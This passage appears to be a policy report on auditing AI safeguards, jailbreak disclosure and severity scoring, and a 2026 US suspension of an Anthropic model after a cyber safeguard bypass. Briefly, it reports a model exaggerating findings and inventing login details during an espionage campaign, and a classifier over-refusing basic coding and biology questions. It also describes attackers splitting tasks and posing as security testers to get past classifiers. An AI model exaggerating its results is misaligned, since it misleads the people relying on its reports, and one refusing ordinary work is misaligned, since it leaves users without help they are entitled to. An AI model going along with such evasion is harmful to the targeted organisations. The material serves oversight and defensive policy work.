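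The reviewers spent about four person-months on the work and had little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They also couldn't tell how long the case was meant to remain valid, or whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ambiguity about "the model" would be an even bigger problem in a case about misuse, because classifiers and account checks lie outside the language model.

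The reviewers found a weakness in DeepMind's argument, which assumed that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. They pointed to July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Outsiders can therefore test a developer's reasoning from public documents, even if they can't check the facts.

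To check whether a company has released the system it tested, an outsider could send the public product the same requests and compare the results. A difference would prove that something had changed, but matching results could miss a change. If 1,000 randomly chosen requests all received the same treatment as before, the rule of three implies that up to about 0.3% of other requests might still be treated differently, possibly including the few that matter for preventing misuse.

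Special hardware might eventually provide stronger evidence. Shah and colleagues describe secure enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that can prove to a remote user which code is running inside them. They propose enclaves mainly to protect against theft, but an auditor could in principle use the same proof to confirm that the tested model and classifiers were in use. The proof would not cover anything outside the enclave, such as whether employees investigate the flags.

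Updates make any verdict short-lived. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Thorough periodic audits would cover things that change slowly, such as management, while automated checks would detect changes in the software.

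A single verdict may also hide differences between versions of the same product. GovAI recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model. For Anthropic, this would mean separate reports on the public Fable models, the Mythos models for vetted users, and the temporary arrangement under which some businesses store no conversations.

Monitoring is the hardest part to check from outside. A customer can see that Anthropic has banned an account, but not how many accounts it should have banned and didn't. An auditor could open test accounts that imitate a slow attack split into parts and see whether anyone noticed. The auditor would also need to inspect records and interview staff to learn whether the company treats real accounts the same way. GovAI notes that today's evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model and don't cover all the others, which include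 access controls and monitoring after release.

### How far companies allow outside checks

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

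Companies commit to little outside scrutiny in their safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Company or measure | Overall score | Score for governance, including audits and oversight |
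|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 companies | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

The gap between the median and the best existing practice is widest in governance, so a typical company could improve a great deal there by copying its competitors' best practices. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its commitments.

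All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A developer that hasn't stated this has no value for T, so it can't complete the final step of the example safety case, however good its tests are.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company could earn credit for promising an outside audit and then choose an unqualified auditor. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding for such a young industry. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, replacing the one they scored. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of G42, which came third, but the researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

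Practice in 2026 has gone somewhat further than these documents require. AISI tests several companies' safeguards, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Both organisations depend on what the companies choose to share. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have limited access and little information or time. They add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

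For GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI had outside evidence about an earlier configuration of the cyber safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final one. In terms of AISI's five steps, OpenAI therefore had to justify the final configuration largely on its own evidence. The auditors that companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord could help fill such gaps in evidence, but only if the companies give them enough access.

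## Handling jailbreaks and misuse after release

A developer that judges its safeguards sufficient still has to expect new jailbreaks after release. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof shows only that a bypass exists, and an attacker might still need years to find it. But the proof suggests that developers need a routine for handling jailbreaks, like those software companies have for security flaws.

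### From report to repair

Someone who discovers a jailbreak may have trouble finding anyone at the developer to report it to. Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no established channel for such reports. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), found that only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

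Having an email address for jailbreak reports doesn't guarantee that a developer will respond to them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

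If the report reaches the right team, its engineers first try to reproduce the jailbreak. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), from the Stanford research centre CRFM, recommends that a report identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name the policy it violates. For a flaw in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answer appears. This figure matters because a model can respond differently to the same message. If a jailbreak works one time in five, an engineer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time.

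Some people publicly claim to have found a jailbreak instead of reporting it to the developer. According to SecurityWeek, a hacker did this shortly after Fable 5's launch, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. An independent team that could reproduce the method would help settle such disagreements.

The engineers then judge how dangerous the jailbreak is by comparing the answers it elicits with those of a helpful-only model and with what weaker models or ordinary tools can produce. This determines how fast they need to act and how much they should disrupt other users.

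Retraining a classifier takes time, so the developer may need a temporary defense, such as lowering the blocking threshold for the affected subject, restricting suspicious accounts or sending more requests to a weaker model. Meanwhile, its staff write new training examples that cover the whole class of weakness.

After retraining the classifier, developers test it against the original method and variations of it. After the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified this figure, but doesn't explain how. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 attempts, all of them blocked, to establish a block rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Even then, the figure would apply only to methods like the ones they tried.

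The developer can now close the report and agree with the person who reported the jailbreak on what she may publish. If the jailbreak is serious, the developer should have told the government much earlier, because officials who first hear of it from someone else have less reason to trust the developer's account.

### How far software security is a guide

Software companies have handled reports like this for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it a limited time, typically a few months, to fix the flaw before making it public. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, and customers eventually learn that they were at risk.

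In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered how well this approach would work for AI safeguards, in *From bugs to bypasses*. They discuss disclosure programmes, which receive reports, and bounty programmes, which also pay for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they broadly welcomed both and offered some practical advice:

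- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Review the safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses this reveals before inviting the public.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique ID numbers.

Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* adds a more basic condition from the two institutions, that a developer must already manage security well or it may mishandle the reports. They also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

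Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely than software flaws. An engineer can often remove a software flaw by correcting the code, but retraining a classifier to catch a jailbreak only makes it more likely to catch similar requests. A fix can reach users faster, however, if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can change the model for everyone at once. Software customers may take months to install an update.

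A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs. Researchers may also have to break a developer's usage policy to find a jailbreak. Companies often promise not to pursue people who report software flaws in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies' security channels exclude them.

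*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, argues that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because it is unclear who owns a vulnerability. That seems too pessimistic, since private notice and a deadline for repair would work for jailbreaks too. The harder problems come from assuming that a flaw has one owner and a permanent fix. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre leave some of these problems unresolved, including how to handle attacks that transfer between models and how to judge severity when nobody knows where a model will be deployed.

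### Bounties and their terms

Developers offer researchers very different terms, even for similar jailbreaks.

| Channel | Who can report | Payment | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological threats | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about the jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The findings, at a time coordinated with Anthropic |
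| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Yes | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
| Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta | No formal programme covers jailbreaks | None | No agreed terms |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms in the first row. Participants get free access to the classifiers on the company's most advanced model and try to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic uses an internal grading rubric to decide the size of each payment. An earlier programme offered up to $15,000 and covered more kinds of weapon.

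Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made its cyber programme more open because of outside pressure after the US government acted against Fable 5. Another reason to treat biology more cautiously is that defenders can repair a software flaw after someone publishes it but have no comparable fix for a pathogen. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it is a weaker reason to forbid a researcher from ever saying that a jailbreak existed.

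Confidentiality can also leave other companies exposed. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find an ordinary security flaw in several AI services to report it to each affected organisation, but its biology bounty forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without permission. If a jailbreak found through the bounty also worked on three other companies' models, those companies might never hear about it.

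Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The agreements would also let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how the system develops. But the restrictions he objects to appear in the companies' own terms.

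Google objects to disclosure programmes for a different reason, saying that jailbreaks require long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method behind it.

Companies may also be reluctant to receive unsolicited reports for legal reasons. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a danger could later help someone prove that the developer was negligent. Ignoring the reports, however, leaves the danger in place.

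Outsiders can learn little about what the bounties have achieved. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites over 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newer classifiers without a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with about a 16% chance that an equally skilled team would find one in 100 hours.

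0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers, has compared how many work on different models. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The suspension cut the testing of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum. The trend is encouraging, but the counts don't measure how dangerous the answers were.

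### The draft severity scale

In July 2026, after disagreeing with the US government about the bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with four axes. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
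| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the method works on | A single software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

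The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were three times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however widely it has spread. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. Help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0, while a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4.

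An assessor can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the weakness will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses. The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from calculating a high one and then arguing for a lower one, but the developer can still be lenient when it scores the separate axes.

Adding the scores can also make very different jailbreaks look alike. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, a jailbreak with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 3 would have the same total as one with 4, 4, 1 and 1. The first gives attackers a little help but is easy to find and use. The second could make a small group as capable as experts at many kinds of attack. An assessor might need to raise the second one's score to reflect its danger.

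### Log4Shell at two different times

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell vulnerability as an example of how uplift changes over time, and works through three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds it. The first two are set in December 2021, when the capability gain is high.

Two jailbreaks could still get different total scores on the same day. A jailbreak that was already public and worked at the first attempt would score high on discoverability and ease of weaponisation, while one that a trusted researcher kept secret and that took many skilled attempts would score low on both.

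The third case takes place today. The model does the same thing as in the other two cases, but the capability gain is now zero, so the jailbreak is CJS-0 even if the method is public and always works.

Log4Shell also shows why an assessor might raise a level. A method that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth and, if the method was secret, zero for discoverability too. Its total score could have looked modest in December 2021, even though software all over the world contained the flaw. Anthropic's draft gives a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

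The scale measures uplift, so it is a poor guide to overall danger. A jailbreak of a well-protected model may drop to CJS-0 because a competitor's poorly protected model can already provide the same help. The first model's developer then has no urgent reason to fix the jailbreak.

### Who should assign the level

Developers know their models best, but a high severity score is embarrassing and can lead to expensive restrictions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers dispute the severity of findings even when an established organisation such as FAR.AI reports them. They suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include these cases in published statistics.

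CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce new jailbreaks, test them on several companies' models and grade them. The NSA's knowledge of real attackers would help it judge how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities. However, CAISI has little money and few staff, and a government deciding whether to restrict a model has a stake in how jailbreaks of that model are graded.

An independent body may be the best place to send most reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose one modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. It would warn every affected company at once, allow a limited time for repairs and publish figures on how long the repairs took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports on AI systems into the centre's existing process. The tool still depends on developers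 choosing to respond.

The scale will probably need changes. CNAS proposes axes similar to three of Anthropic's, but adds "depth", which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an agent's extended task. Testing of Fable 5 supports this distinction. CNAS relays Anthropic's report that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agent tasks. CNAS doesn't say whether this jailbreak was universal.

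Resilient Cyber draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US federal agencies used these scores to decide which flaws to fix first. But a basic CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or how important the affected system is. CISA has since replaced this approach with one that considers such factors. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

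Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, to maintain the scale. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, NIST and the NSA. As of early December 2026, Anthropic did not appear to have released a later version of its scale, and no other developer appeared to have adopted the scale.

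### Finding misuse that nobody reports

A criminal with a working jailbreak has no reason to report it, so the developer also has to look for misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can use models to fix weapons and plan attacks.

Classifiers examine requests and answers as they occur, but investigators can compare activity over weeks and across accounts. They might group accounts that share payment details, network addresses or unusual working patterns. Suppose 30 linked accounts send a total of 300 requests, and six are flagged. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 300 ordinary requests would produce only 0.15 flags on average.

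The accounts might still belong to a biology laboratory, so investigators have to examine what they were doing before banning anyone.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and publicly described it two months later as an espionage campaign. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

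The group had split its work into tasks that each looked harmless, and claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. The model couldn't verify that claim, any more than a classifier can determine whether a penetration tester has permission.

By the time Anthropic intervened, the attackers had got into a small number of their targets. Over about ten days, the company investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers. Monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent all of it. Anthropic revealed little about what first made it suspicious, so outsiders can't judge whether a more careful group would have escaped notice.

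Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions in each intrusion. Several security experts doubted that the model had been so autonomous, and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers had invented nothing new. Others complained that the company had not published technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, which other organisations could have used to check their own systems. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings and made up login details.

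The missing indicators are the most serious of these problems. Outsiders could reasonably accept that Anthropic found and stopped real misuse, but without technical evidence they had to take its word for who was responsible and how much the model had done.

### Evidence from 832 banned accounts

In 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The users sought help with all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, from researching a target to damaging it, and with 482 of its narrower techniques.

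This is good evidence that misuse is varied and that a developer can't concentrate on one stage of an attack. It doesn't reliably show how common each method is, because Anthropic selected accounts it had enough detail about and left out others it had banned. The study also can't include anyone the company never caught. A ban doesn't establish uplift either, since the account's owner might have managed just as well with ordinary tools.

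### Sharing what developers find

An attacker banned by one company can open an account with another, so developers need to warn each other. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says the forum has set up a system for sharing information about threats among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's comparison, is not among them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the system.

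Governments can use similar information from developers to warn likely victims and investigate attackers. A developer usually sees only accounts and conversations, while an intelligence agency may be able to connect them to a known group. In return, the agency can tell the developer what else to look for. Sharing technical indicators and summaries is often enough for this, and exposes less about ordinary users than handing over whole conversations.

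CNAS recommends monthly meetings at which CAISI, the NSA and developers would discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. It also recommends a permanent process for sharing jailbreak reports within the US government, so that officials don't have to improvise one during a crisis. Anthropic (2026) goes further, proposing that the law require frontier developers to disclose risks and incidents continually. Such a law would need to define "incident" carefully. If the definition covered only attacks that had caused damage, a developer could keep quiet about a universal jailbreak until someone had used it to cause damage.

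## When government and developer disagree: the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government had no established procedure for handling a reported jailbreak. When it learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, it used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide the same day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the government's action as its first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model.

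### Distrust before the launch

The two sides were already on bad terms. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The government and Anthropic then disagreed over who could use Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

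The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, the bypass may have triggered the controls without being the main reason for them.

Accounts differ on whether the government had cleared the launch on 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A second source close to Anthropic said in a Reuters story that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). But sources quoted by FOX Business say officials had warned Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of the 2 June executive order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export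 controls on latest AI models*). The agencies had not yet designed the review that the order called for, so there was no formal approval for Anthropic to obtain.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

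Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says it is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative. A source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private, which leaves the question open. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

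The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that a caller at 1 p.m. cited a "national security threat" without giving details and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Officials told FOX Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

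Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. US export rules also treat giving a foreigner in the country access to controlled technology as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users.

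### The return in stages

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and kept the right to change the list at any time.

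The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if the main concern was who had access, because the government knew who the approved organisations were but could not know who was using Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved US organisations.

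### What the bypass yielded

According to Anthropic, the bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A company source told Reuters that the flaws were already known and patched (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 was blocking as part of its safety margin.

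Anthropic made this comparison itself, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because Amazon does not appear to have published its report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, and that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of question defenders normally ask. Her view is the best independent support for Anthropic's account, although Anthropic chose to show her the report.

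The government side's accounts are vaguer and contradict each other. Axios' sources said that Amazon had gained access to some of the model's abilities, while FOX Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked all of its cyber abilities. What FOX Business described would amount to a universal jailbreak in cybersecurity, and nobody has published evidence of one.

Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the same bypass would also help Fable 5 find flaws that only it can find, because the demonstration used a flaw that any capable model can find. Testers would have to try the bypass on software with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but its published account describes no test of this kind. Officials may have had in mind that the bypass could expose such an ability. CyberScoop reports that they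 reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

### The repair and who checked it

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests are sent to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. The fix therefore did little to stop attackers from finding those flaws, and would have improved security mainly if the bypass could also have been used to find more dangerous ones.

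The classifier also hindered harmless users. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a connection to Amazon's board, relays complaints that Fable 5 had begun restricting more coding tasks and refusing basic biology questions. These complaints don't establish how often the classifier made mistakes.

Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published that assessment. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its model evaluations, so the lack of a published assessment is weak evidence for or against Anthropic's claim.

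The closest thing to official confirmation is a post by Lutnick, quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This confirms that the government reviewed the model before lifting the controls, but doesn't show how strong the government found the safeguards.

If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view accurately, the Commerce Department's own testers rated highly the original safeguards of the model it suspended. The testers may have formed that view only during the suspension, when they had the Amazon report and more time.

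### The case for acting quickly

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. This may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, although Amazon had bypassed only Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration so that the government could first make sure its own defences were ready.

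Speed matters because a mistaken suspension is easier to undo than the harm from leaving a badly compromised model online. The government can restore access a few days later, but attackers can use a few days of access to collect flaws in banks' or hospitals' software, and they keep that knowledge after the model is gone. Officials could therefore reasonably act on incomplete evidence, at least for a day or two. This argument weakens as a suspension continues, because officials have more time to examine the evidence and customers lose more.

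The administration also blamed Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated, had moved to fix it or pause access. Anthropic's side says the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details to work from. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, though an engineer would struggle to repair a classifier in 90 minutes even with full details.

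Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before Congress in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that when a congresswoman asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, but he did not describe its findings. He also said that letters of this kind do not require approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

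### The case against a recall

Anthropic complied with the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier models. AISI's finding that it could break every system it tested up to the end of 2025 supports this claim. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

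But officials did not claim to apply such a rule to everyone. They said that other models were below the level Mythos had reached, and Anthropic had warned that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous to release without safeguards. A bypass of Fable 5 could therefore matter more than a similar bypass of a weaker model. Whether this one did depends on which capabilities it gave access to, and neither side has shown that publicly.

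Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The government's legal authority was also uncertain. The government relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that foreign military intelligence might obtain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps in this reasoning, which were treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and treating remote access to the model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law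 to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

### Customers and allies without notice

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products lost access overnight, as did the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. Neither group had done anything wrong or had any way to appeal.

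British ministers could do little. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a minister said that AISI had tested both models before release and that the UK was in touch with the US government, but she would not comment on when access might return. One peer defended the Americans, arguing that they had found a security flaw and used the legislation available to them, with no hidden agenda.

Another peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but not the peer's account of the results. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay launches, though that power couldn't have restored access once the US government had cut it off.

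*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that the episode will push other countries to develop their own models or rely on open ones, including Chinese ones. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* of August 2026, five Democratic senators noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence of what investors expected.

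### Anthropic's four commitments

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government. Anthropic set few deadlines or quantities, so the last column lists possible evidence that it had kept each commitment.

| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Let government partners test important new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from its staff | A dated statement from the testers saying what they received and when |
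| Rapid sharing | Tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing | A log of notices that an auditor could inspect |
| Joint research | Create teams for shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing | Figures for staff and computing |
| A common standard | Work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing | A published standard that several developers use |

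The fourth has the clearest public evidence, Anthropic's draft severity scale, though that is not yet a shared standard. Anthropic's work with the government on access to Mythos 5.1 in September is in the spirit of the first, but choosing who may use a model is different from letting officials test it. The second and third mostly involve private exchanges, so the lack of public evidence doesn't mean that Anthropic has failed to keep them.

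Lutnick's letter of 30 June also contained conditions. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report any malicious activity. The last of these sounds broader than Anthropic's public promise to report significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, so the commitments are less voluntary than the company's announcement suggests.

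Other developers can draw the same lesson. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler also presented the controls as a step towards objective standards for reviewing every frontier model.

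### What could have settled the dispute

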